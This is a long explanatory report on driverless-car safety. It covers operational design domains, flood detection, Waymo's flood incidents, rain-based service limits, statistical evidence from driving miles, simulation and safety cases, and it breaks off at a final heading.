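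The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD), in SAE International's J3016, lists weather, geography, time of day and road or traffic features as examples of conditions an ODD can specify. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, considers that definition ambiguous and instead treats an ODD as a list of statements that must all be true. One example states that the road is a motorway, that it has no pedestrians, and that the car's speed is at most 60 km/h.

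ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a common vocabulary for these statements. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). An earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), uses the same three groups and lists "flooded roadways" and "standing water" as separate surface conditions. It also lets one limit depend on another, so a car's top speed could be 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

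Khastgir includes the operational design domain of a real trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist rules out flooded ground and allows standing water in "small depths only", without giving a number. A second version, written as sentences, allows standing water without any depth limit. An engineer who worked from the second version could let the vehicle into water of any depth.

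Gaps in an ODD matter too. Under the "permissive" reading Shakeri describes, a system may drive in any condition the ODD doesn't mention, so an ODD that leaves out smoke allows the car to drive through smoke. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car may encounter, so the car also needs a way to stop safely when it leaves its ODD.

### How does the car check that it is still inside?

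ODD monitoring compares the conditions the car measures with each statement in the ODD. Some statements are much easier to check than others.

| Limit | How the car can check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area and road type | Its position on the stored map | Poor positioning or an outdated map |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Very little |
| Rain intensity | A rain sensor or weather feed | Rain varies over short distances |
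| No flooded roads | Cameras, lidar and mapped road heights | The software mistakes water for road |

If the car misses 20 per cent of floods, its monitor will treat those roads as inside the ODD. Even when the car detects the water, it may not be able to tell how deep it is, as Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains in WSB-TV's *Here's why a Waymo stopped driving when it hit floodwaters* (2026).

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the response to leaving an operational design domain into three steps, using driverless lorries as its example. The lorry has to measure a condition correctly, recognise that it breaks a limit, and carry out a safe manoeuvre. If these steps succeed 90, 99 and 95 per cent of the time, the whole response succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. The paper suggests tracking how often the system misses snowfall, and an operator could track missed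 floods in the same way.

A car can also pass every check and still be in conditions its software handles badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained system has only an approximate model of its ODD, which leaves parts of it poorly covered. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that limits set for the whole system don't always match the limits of the training data. For example, an ODD might allow both night driving and rain of up to 10 mm/h, even though the training data contain hardly any rainy nights.

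### What do narrow limits achieve?

Narrow limits reduce the number of situations that developers have to test. Four road types, three speed bands, five classes of rain and three kinds of light make 180 combinations. With 1,000 test drives, a developer could try each one five or six times. A service restricted to two road types, one speed band and two classes of rain, but still running in all three kinds of light, has 12 combinations, so the same 1,000 drives allow about 83 for each. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) makes the same argument about the scope of testing and safety cases.

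Lower speeds can make an inadequate detector good enough. A car that recognises deep water only at 25 m can't stop in time from 40 mph. From 25 mph, the same car needs about 21 m, so it stops just short of the water.

A smaller area also helps keep the map up to date. If a fleet drives 20,000 miles a day over 1,000 miles of street, it passes each point about 20 times a day on average and has many chances to record a new pit or closed lane. If the same fleet covered 20,000 miles of street, it would pass each point only about once a day.

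### Where do missed hazards do the most harm?

The danger of a missed hazard depends on where the car is and how fast it is going. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models this with eight possible states for the car. The car is either at a junction or on the "free" road between junctions, either above or below 15 m/s (34 mph), and either braking for a hazard or not.

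The researchers estimated how often a car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. They counted a hazard whenever a driver decelerated at 2 m/s² or more. In the model, all crashes above 15 m/s count as serious and all slower ones as minor.

The first set of calculations isolates perception. In them, the car responds perfectly to any hazard it detects immediately. It overlooks a small share of hazards at first but always detects them after a short delay. It can't crash during that delay, but by then it may be too late to avoid a crash.

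Popov and colleagues gave the car the same miss rate in each hazardous state in turn. In fast driving, misses on the free road led to more serious accidents than misses at junctions, but in slow driving, misses at junctions did more harm. They therefore recommend improving perception first for fast driving on the free road, then for fast driving at junctions, slow driving at junctions, and slow driving on the free road.

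When the car missed one hazard in 1,000 in each of the four hazardous states, it had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident and a 0.12 per cent chance of a minor one over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. Reducing the miss rate to one in 10,000 made both kinds of accident about ten times less likely.

The results for fast driving probably reflect how often hazards occur in each place. In the recordings, drivers travelling above 15 m/s began braking 2,870 times on the free road but only twice within a junction. The order could be different in a city with different roads.

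These results support keeping cars off fast roads, though part of the benefit comes from the model's assumptions. The model includes only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so a slow crash in it can't be serious. A real car can kill a pedestrian at 30 mph, or float away after entering a flood at walking pace. The model's hazards also pass after a short time, whereas floodwater may stay or get deeper.

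In another set of calculations, the car's perception was perfect but it sometimes made bad decisions. At the higher of two assumed failure rates, the chance of a serious accident over the same period was 1.2 per cent, about 12 times the figure for missed hazards. The comparison is loose, because the model uses a rate over time for decision failures and a probability per hazard for missed hazards. But it suggests that bad decisions matter too, as they did in San Antonio.

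### What can stand in for "no flooded roads"?

A car can't reliably measure whether a road is flooded, so operators instead use forecasts, rain intensity and maps of low ground to decide where and when it drives. Waymo set interim weather limits of this kind after the San Antonio flood.

A rain limit depends heavily on the period and area it covers, and Khastgir requires an ODD to state both. San Antonio's airport recorded 112 mm of rain on the day of the April flood, which averages 4.7 mm/h over 24 hours. Khastgir classes that as moderate rain. In Atlanta in May, one weather station recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). That averages 54 mm/h, which Khastgir classes as "violent" rain, the second-highest class.

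The heaviest rain in Atlanta fell on a small area. If 5 per cent of a service area gets 54 mm/h and the rest gets 2 mm/h, the average is only 4.6 mm/h, so an operator relying on the average would see no reason to suspend the service.

A local rain gauge could have given a warning even though the official alert lagged behind the storm. The station's two hours of rain ended at 5:50 p.m., and a Waymo car got stuck on North Avenue at around 6 p.m., according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta* (2026). If the rain fell steadily, the gauge would have collected 10 mm within about 11 minutes. It is unclear whether Waymo was receiving data from that station.

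Rain is also a poor guide to when the danger has passed. The UK government's *transport hazard summary surface water* notes that the intense rain behind such floods usually lasts less than six hours, but pumping the water off a road can take weeks. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026), when Waymo paused its service there in November, it told riders in its app that service would resume once road conditions had improved and the forecast was clear. Requiring both conditions is sensible, though someone still has to check the roads.

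A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, without warning from a forecast or rain gauge. *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (Barfuss, 2023) estimates that the two countries have 260,000 breaks a year, or 11.1 per 100 miles of pipe. At that rate, a city with 3,000 miles of mains has about 333 breaks a year. If one in a hundred floods a street deeply, the city has about three such floods a year.

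Maps of low ground are more useful here, because water from a burst main also runs downhill. But they only help if cars avoid the low roads in all weather, since a main can burst on a dry day.

### How many floods would a rain limit prevent?

Suppose deep floods occur somewhere in a service area on 20 days a year, 17 because of rain and 3 because of burst water mains. On each flood day when the service is running, its cars come to deep water five times. They detect it and stop 80 per cent of the time, so on average one car drives in.

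The next table compares three limits, using assumed rates. The figures also depend on the assumption that the operator always suspends the service before any car reaches the water.

| Suspend service above | Flood days avoided | Flood days with cars running | Needless suspensions (days) | Cars entering deep water per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/h | 8 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 25 mm/h | 14 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
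| 7.6 mm/h | 16 | 4 | 60 | 4 |

Lowering the rain limit from 50 to 25 mm/h keeps six cars out of the water but adds 14 needless suspensions. Lowering it again to 7.6 mm/h saves only two more cars and adds 44 needless suspensions. The service is then closed for 76 days, about a fifth of the year. Three of the four remaining floods come from burst mains, which a rain limit cannot keep cars away from.

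In this example, better detection prevents more cars from entering deep water than the strictest rain limit does. If the cars recognise deep water and stop 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, the number entering it halves in every row. With the 25 mm/h limit, three cars a year would enter deep water, fewer than under the strictest limit with the original detector. Better detection also helps when a burst main floods the road.

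Closing only the most dangerous roads is another good option. Suppose low-lying roads account for 80 per cent of the times cars come to deep water. The operator could close those roads above 7.6 mm/h of rain and suspend the whole service above 25 mm/h. With the original detector, an average of 4.4 cars a year would enter deep water, nearly as few as under the strictest limit. The whole service would close on 30 days instead of 76.

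### Is stopping always safe?

A car that can't continue within its ODD should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It might stop in its lane, pull over or first drive to a safer place. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety. It also argues that a car needs responses between driving normally and shutting down. For example, a car could slow down or take another route when its assessment of the road ahead is uncertain.

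Stopping in a lane can be very dangerous on a fast road. Suppose heavy rain limits visibility to 100 m and a driver going 65 mph comes up behind a stopped robotaxi. With the 2.5-second reaction time and gentle braking that road designers assume, the driver covers 73 m before braking and hits the robotaxi at about 57 mph. A driver who reacted faster and braked harder would hit it at a lower speed or avoid it, but many drivers might come up behind the robotaxi during a long stop.

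A car that stops in a flood can be in more danger with every minute. Suppose rain falls at 54 mm/h and a pool on the road collects all the water from an area 20 times its size, with none escaping. The pool would rise by about 1.8 cm a minute, although more slowly as it spread. At 1.8 cm a minute, a car that stopped in 10 cm of water would be in 28 cm after ten minutes, which is enough to endanger an electric car's battery. The water would be 64 cm deep after half an hour, which is roughly how long Waymo's staff took to move a car from a flooded San Francisco junction.

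A car that stops 10 m before the water on a 5 per cent ramp is 50 cm higher than the water's edge. In the same example, the water takes almost 28 minutes to reach the car. Reversing to higher ground is safer still, where traffic allows.

WSB-TV reported that Ayesha Imran's car got stuck beside a stopped Waymo car in the Atlanta storm, and she climbed out of a window with a stranger's help. The Waymo car was empty, but a passenger might have needed to escape the same way. Engadget reported that another Waymo car, stopped in the road in San Francisco, told its passenger to stay inside. Staying inside is usually good advice in traffic but could be fatal in rising water.

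Pulling over can also make things worse. Rachael Knudsen's car in Atlanta pulled over in a flooded car park. When it later got stuck under a bridge, the app estimated a 54-minute wait for roadside help, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A human-driven car picked her up after about 20 minutes.

Remote help is least dependable when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and groups of Waymo cars stopped at the same junctions. The cars had a rule to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that this works for isolated faults, but this outage affected much of the city. In April 2026 at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city,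 according to Semafor.

Suppose ten remote workers receive help requests from 40 cars in the same minute and need three minutes for each. The last ten cars would wait nine minutes before anyone looks at their camera feeds. In the flood example, the water would rise 16 cm in that time. The storm could also disrupt the phone network the workers depend on.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sensibly proposes that remotely driven vehicles should operate only where they can reach a safe state without the remote driver or the connection. Under this rule, a robotaxi would avoid any underpass where it could not safely stop or turn back unaided.

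### Do narrow limits make the service useless?

A taxi service that closes in heavy rain is unavailable when many people want it most. After the April flood, Waymo's San Antonio service stayed closed for more than a week, its longest known stoppage at the time, according to Government Technology. A suspension doesn't necessarily make passengers safer, because some will drive themselves through the same storm. Banning the cars from fast roads makes many longer trips impractical.

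The usual reply is that operators can start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. Khastgir describes gradually adding conditions to a car's operational design domain during development. Popov and colleagues note that companies commonly introduce new self-driving vehicles on a small scale, and cite an argument that this is inevitable because early claims of very high safety may be wrong. Starting small limits how many people are exposed to an undiscovered error.

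Evidence gathered under narrow restrictions may not apply outside them. A million miles of driving in dry weather shows very little about how a car handles floodwater, and an operator that suspends service before every storm doesn't collect that evidence. New places also bring new problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations as the company expanded to 15 US cities.

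Operators can collect some of this evidence with a trained human driver in the car, who can take over if the software misses the water. They could then raise the rain limit on a few well-drained roads before raising it across a city. They should also be ready to tighten limits again before a regulator does, as California did with Waymo on the state's freeways.

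## How many miles of driving would show that rare hazards are handled?

Miles driven safely are weak evidence that a car can handle floods, because it can drive a very long way without encountering one. An operator could count encounters with floods instead, but it would need hundreds to show that failures are rare, and each software update makes the earlier encounters less relevant.

### The zero-failure rule

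Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a failure on every mile, and the miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After a million miles without a failure, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but a million miles isn't enough to show that.

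*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the distance required. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

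The required mileage falls as the human death rate rises. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the requirement to about 252 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove this level of safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. A large commercial fleet can drive that far, but only after the public has started riding in it.

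### How many floods would a car have to handle?

The same rule works for a single hazard if *n* counts encounters instead of miles. For floods too deep for the car, a failure means driving into the water. To show that the car fails at fewer than 1 per cent of these floods, it has to handle 299 of them without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the car comes to such a flood once every million miles (an assumed rate), that takes about 300 million miles.

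| Failure rate to rule out | Floods needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Miles needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 29 million |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 299 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 | 3 billion |

Waymo had recorded just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to its safety data page. The fleet added nearly 4 million miles a week over that period, so at the assumed rate it would encounter 299 floods in about a year and a half. It would take longer in practice, because Waymo suspends service before many storms.

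The encounters also have to be independent. If 20 Waymo cars reach the same flooded underpass in one evening and all of them stop, that is closer to one success than to 20, because they run much the same software.

Evidence from before the road test can reduce the number of encounters needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, such as 80 per cent confidence that the car meets its engineering target. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If *θ* is the earlier confidence, *ε* the target failure rate and *p* the rate to rule out, the confidence after *n* encounters without a failure is at least

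*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If an assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one flood in 1,000, then 173 floods without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent. If the assessor starts out only 50 per cent confident, it takes 326, which is more than the simple rule requires, though the comparison is rough because "confidence" means something different in that rule. The assessor can rely on the smaller number only if the 80 per cent is justified, and good results on dry roads would not justify it for floods.

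The tally also needs to include needless stops, because a car that stopped on every wet road would pass the 299-flood test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when software failed but not whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

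### Why fixing each failure may not be enough

Floods are one of many rare hazards. Philip Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving has a "long tail" or "heavy tail", meaning a huge number of situations that are each very unlikely but together too common to ignore. Some involve an unfamiliar object, and others combine familiar things in a new way, such as a person holding a stop sign on a pole, who may be a construction worker about to turn it round.

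*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that driving, finding failures and fixing them may never make a car acceptably safe if the tail of rare situations is heavy enough. Suppose one world has 10,000 kinds of rare situation that each turn up once per 100 million miles, and another has 100,000 kinds that each turn up once per billion miles. A car in either world meets a rare situation about every 10,000 miles, but fixing the failures from one kind prevents only a tenth as many failures per mile in the second world.

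Suppose a developer fixes the car's handling of each kind of hazard after a single encounter. The early driving records from the two worlds would look almost the same. After 271 million miles, however, the fleet in the first world has met about 93 per cent of the kinds and meets a new one only about every 150,000 miles. The fleet in the second world has met about 24 per cent and still meets a new one every 13,000 miles.

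A good model can handle some situations it has never encountered, so the comparison is too pessimistic in that respect. It is also too optimistic about fixing problems, because one encounter may not be enough. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Koopman doubts that developers will solve this in the foreseeable future and regards remote workers as an essential part of the system. For that to work, the car has to detect when it needs help, which it won't do if it has mistaken floodwater for road.

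### How can anyone count hazards that no car has met?

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not seen before. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives the formula:

chance of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

If a fleet has logged 2,000 rare encounters, and 60 kinds appear exactly once among them, about 60 / 2,000 = 3 per cent of new rare encounters will be of an unseen kind. This works because an encounter taken out of the log would be new to the fleet only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 60 of the 2,000.

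At 3 per cent, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has a rare encounter every 10,000 miles would meet something new about 12 times a week. The estimate suits this problem because it works particularly well for heavy-tailed distributions, as Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) found in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*.

The answer depends heavily on how the analyst sorts encounters into kinds. If "flooded road" is a single kind with 40 entries, it adds nothing to the estimate. If the analyst separates underpasses from open roads, night from day and still water from flowing water, several of the new kinds may have only one entry each. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only make the blind spot look smaller. They count kinds with too few examples as well as kinds with none. When they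 divided data from wearable motion sensors into fine categories, about 95 per cent of the activity belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They did not test cars, and fine enough categories will make almost any dataset look short of examples.

A fleet's log also leaves out floods that the software never recognised and nobody reported. It covers only the places where the fleet has already driven, so a log from Phoenix would give a poor estimate for a wetter city. The 3 per cent figure also doesn't account for harm, so Pal and colleagues propose a version that gives more weight to dangerous kinds of hazard.

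### What has happened over 271 million driverless miles?

Waymo publishes the largest driverless safety record. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, while human drivers would have been in 3.77 over the same distance. This is a reduction of 82 per cent, or 841 crashes in total. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent lower, at about three instead of 58.

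Waymo's crash count comes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

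The comparison does not adjust directly for weather or time of day. Waymo's cars stay off the road in some storms when people still drive, but this probably explains little of the difference. If 10 per cent of the human injury crashes happened in weather that Waymo avoided, removing them would lower the reduction only from 82 to 80 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found a similar result in an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely between cities, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where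 the sample was small. The calculation is based on 64 driverless crashes, and IIHS had to judge which incidents a person would have reported.

The insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which avoids that judgement. Working with Waymo, it found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent car models. The three studies use different measures of harm and agree on a large reduction, though all depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

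Koopman is more sceptical, calling Waymo's claims overstated in a reader discussion on his website and adding that they would not apply to other companies anyway. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that human crash rates vary widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. This is a fair warning about company data in general, but it is less persuasive against the injury result, because IIHS built its own comparison and got almost the same figure.

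The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total mileage is close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths. The human death rate RAND used also covers all roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles.

### How can a car with few crashes have a blind spot for floods?

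Floods are so rare that a car could fail at every one and still have an excellent safety record. If Waymo's cars had encountered 271 deep floods, driven into every one, and injured someone in a tenth of them, that would add 27 injury crashes to the roughly 182 on record. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 80 per cent.

The real incidents affect the record even less. In April 2026, floodwater carried an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, which is not among the five areas the record covers. Nobody was hurt, so the event would not have counted as an injury crash anyway. The record also leaves out the freeways where the cars drove into closed lanes.

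If the comparison is sound, driverless cars have avoided hundreds of injury crashes, and their failures on rare hazards, such as the one that left a car in a creek, don't change that. Skeptic makes this argument against judging driverless cars by headlines in the United States, where 39,254 people died on the roads in 2024.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that risk can shift from one group to another even when the total falls. Fewer crashes at junctions don't protect road workers if cars keep entering their work zones. An average also depends on where the fleet drives. If an operator moved into a city with 20 times as many floods, a failure to recognize floodwater would matter 20 times as much, and the operator could not have predicted this from its old record.

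A good average is therefore a reason to keep the cars running while engineers fix a particular fault, but it doesn't show that the fault is small.

### Are these "edge cases"?

Companies and commentators often call such events edge cases, meaning rare or unusual situations. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, reports that Waymo uses the term for unscripted moments like those in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. After a fireworks show that drew more than 100,000 people, Waymo cars blocked junctions, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks.

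Four days later, the regulator's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). He said the agency had documented multiple cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that a system performs inadequately although no part of it is broken.

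The letter does not name a company, but it followed several high-profile incidents between Waymo's cars and emergency crews, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). NHTSA said it would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions.

Koopman keeps the term "edge case" but defines it as anything with too few examples in the training data, however common it is on the road. A fire scene could be an edge case if the car's developer had neglected to include enough of them in the training data. Although Koopman and Morrison disagree about the term, neither accepts it as an excuse.

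Part of the disagreement comes from whether people count encounters per driver or across a fleet. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles hazard about every 83 years, and could reasonably call it rare. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet it about four times a week, so its operator should have a tested response even if it calls the hazard rare. The 4 July crowds were predictable without such counts because the date was known in advance.

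### What can track tests and simulation add?

On a closed course, engineers can flood a road and drive a car with real sensors up to the water. At 20 runs a day, the car would complete 299 runs in 15 days, but 299 runs at the same flood would mostly show that the car can handle that flood. Engineers could instead build 30 different floods and drive at each one ten times. If the flood's layout determined whether the car stopped, those runs would be closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 per cent.

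The choice of test cases therefore matters more than the number of runs. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a framework for structured testing and suggests a library of cases that companies could share. For floods, the cases could vary in depth, light, slope and what the water reflects.

Simulation can run far more variations. Waymo replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about mistakes people make, but they can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because the crashes all came from human driving.

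Waymo has also developed a world model, a neural network that generates driving scenes along with the sensor data a car would record in them. It can generate floods and other scenes the company's cars have rarely or never encountered. This is a promising way to find failures before anyone is at risk. But generated water might look convincing to a person and still be easier for the software to detect than real water.

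Engineers can check the simulation's physics first. Simulated water should reflect as much light at each distance as real water does and produce the same missing and upside-down lidar echoes.

A better check is whether simulated water causes the same mistakes as real water. The flood recordings from Brisbane include four sites filmed both flooded and dry. Engineers could add simulated water to the dry recordings, run the same detector on the simulated and real floods, and compare its misses at each distance.

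The detector should miss the same floods in simulation as in reality, not just the same number. Suppose it misses 30 of 100 real floods and 30 of the 100 simulated copies. If the errors were unrelated, it would miss about nine floods in both versions by chance. An overlap of nine would therefore mean that the simulation was as difficult as reality but for different reasons, while an overlap of 25 would suggest that it reproduces what misleads the detector. Engineers should keep some real floods out of the simulator's development for this comparison, or they may only confirm that it can copy the examples it was built from.

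Even a realistic simulator doesn't produce a failure rate for the road by itself. If a car handles 99 per cent of 10,000 simulated floods correctly, its failure rate on real roads still depends on how often each kind of flood occurs there. Some road statistics also rely on simulation. Salako and Muhammad explain that braking changes what happens next, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it to decide whether it was necessary. That judgement depends on the model used in the simulation.

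### What does a software update do to the earlier evidence?

The zero-failure rule assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But driverless cars often get new software, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested.

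Under that rule, a fleet would almost never finish a test. If it drives 4 million miles a week, encounters one flood per million miles and gets new software every six weeks, each version encounters about 24 floods. Even if a version handles all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 12 per cent.

Discarding all earlier evidence is usually too strict, because many updates have nothing to do with water. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a compromise for a car that drives in the same city in a new season. The assessor first justifies a belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, then combines the old record with new driving. Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to new software versions. If a car handled 200 floods before an update and 100 after it, all without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1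 per cent if the old record counts in full and about 3 per cent without it.

A few new encounters can rule out a disastrous update. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an update has damaged flood detection so badly that the car fails half the time. After five floods without a failure, that chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. But five floods are far too few to detect a smaller change, such as a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent.

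Developers can narrow the gap by replaying sensor recordings of real floods through each new version before release. This tests perception, although a recording can't show what the sensors would have measured if the car had taken a different path. Waymo says it evaluates every new release against set criteria, and its reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in both March and June 2026. That suggests its updates did not make everyday driving noticeably worse, but the figure would hardly change if an update had made the cars worse at handling floods.

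The same problem arises when the update is meant to fix how the car handles floods. A company might reasonably argue that earlier failures no longer count because the software has changed, but it would then need a separate argument for still counting the earlier successes.

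## What evidence should a safety case contain before driverless service begins?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a flooded underpass, a good one would include separate tests of whether the car recognises the water and whether it responds correctly. It would also state, before testing, which results would prove the argument wrong.

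### Why reliable parts are not enough

Reliability engineers traditionally ask how often parts break. If a computer fails once in 10,000 hours, they can add a second one, and the car loses both only if they fail together. A second computer doesn't help a car that mistakes floodwater for road, because two working computers running the same software make the same mistake.

Carmakers use two complementary standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without such faults.

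ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a circumstance on the road that sets off the dangerous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the weakness that the condition exposes, either a technical limitation or a gap in the specification. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's poor classification.

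At the underpass, the triggering condition might be still water that reflects a dark roof. The detector has a technical limitation if it recognises such water only within 25 m. If the planner has no rule for water of unknown depth, its specification is incomplete, and improving the detector would not fix that.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* from Aurora, a US developer of self-driving lorries, gives an example of each.

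| Scenario | Aurora's example | A flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder | A shallow puddle that the car crosses safely |
| Known, hazardous | Icy roads, where Aurora does not operate | Deep water that the detector misses at night |
| Unknown, hazardous | A lorry carrying windmill blades, if no developer had thought of it | A flood that has washed the road away, if no developer had thought of it |
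| Unknown, not hazardous | A helicopter landing on the highway, which the lorry should avoid as a generic object | Floating foam that the car stops for anyway |

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers need to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is unlikely enough to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. They try to find those unknown scenarios, then fix the system or restrict its use.

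Waymo's cars got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix the year before the San Antonio failure, so the company can't reasonably attribute that failure to a hazard nobody had imagined.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car will not drive into deep water", into narrower claims that engineers can test. The evidence is the test results, and the argument is the reasoning for why those results support the claim.

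Suppose a company claims that its car can stop within 49 m from 40 mph, and cites braking tests on a dry track as evidence. The company also has to explain why those tests apply to a wet underpass. If the car can brake at only 3.4 m/s² there instead of 4 m/s², it needs 56 m to stop, and the claim is false even though the tests were sound.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to draw a safety case as a tree, with the broad claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and assumptions attached to the claims that depend on them. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, engineers can trace which claims are no longer supported.

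### What do the standards ask about learned perception?

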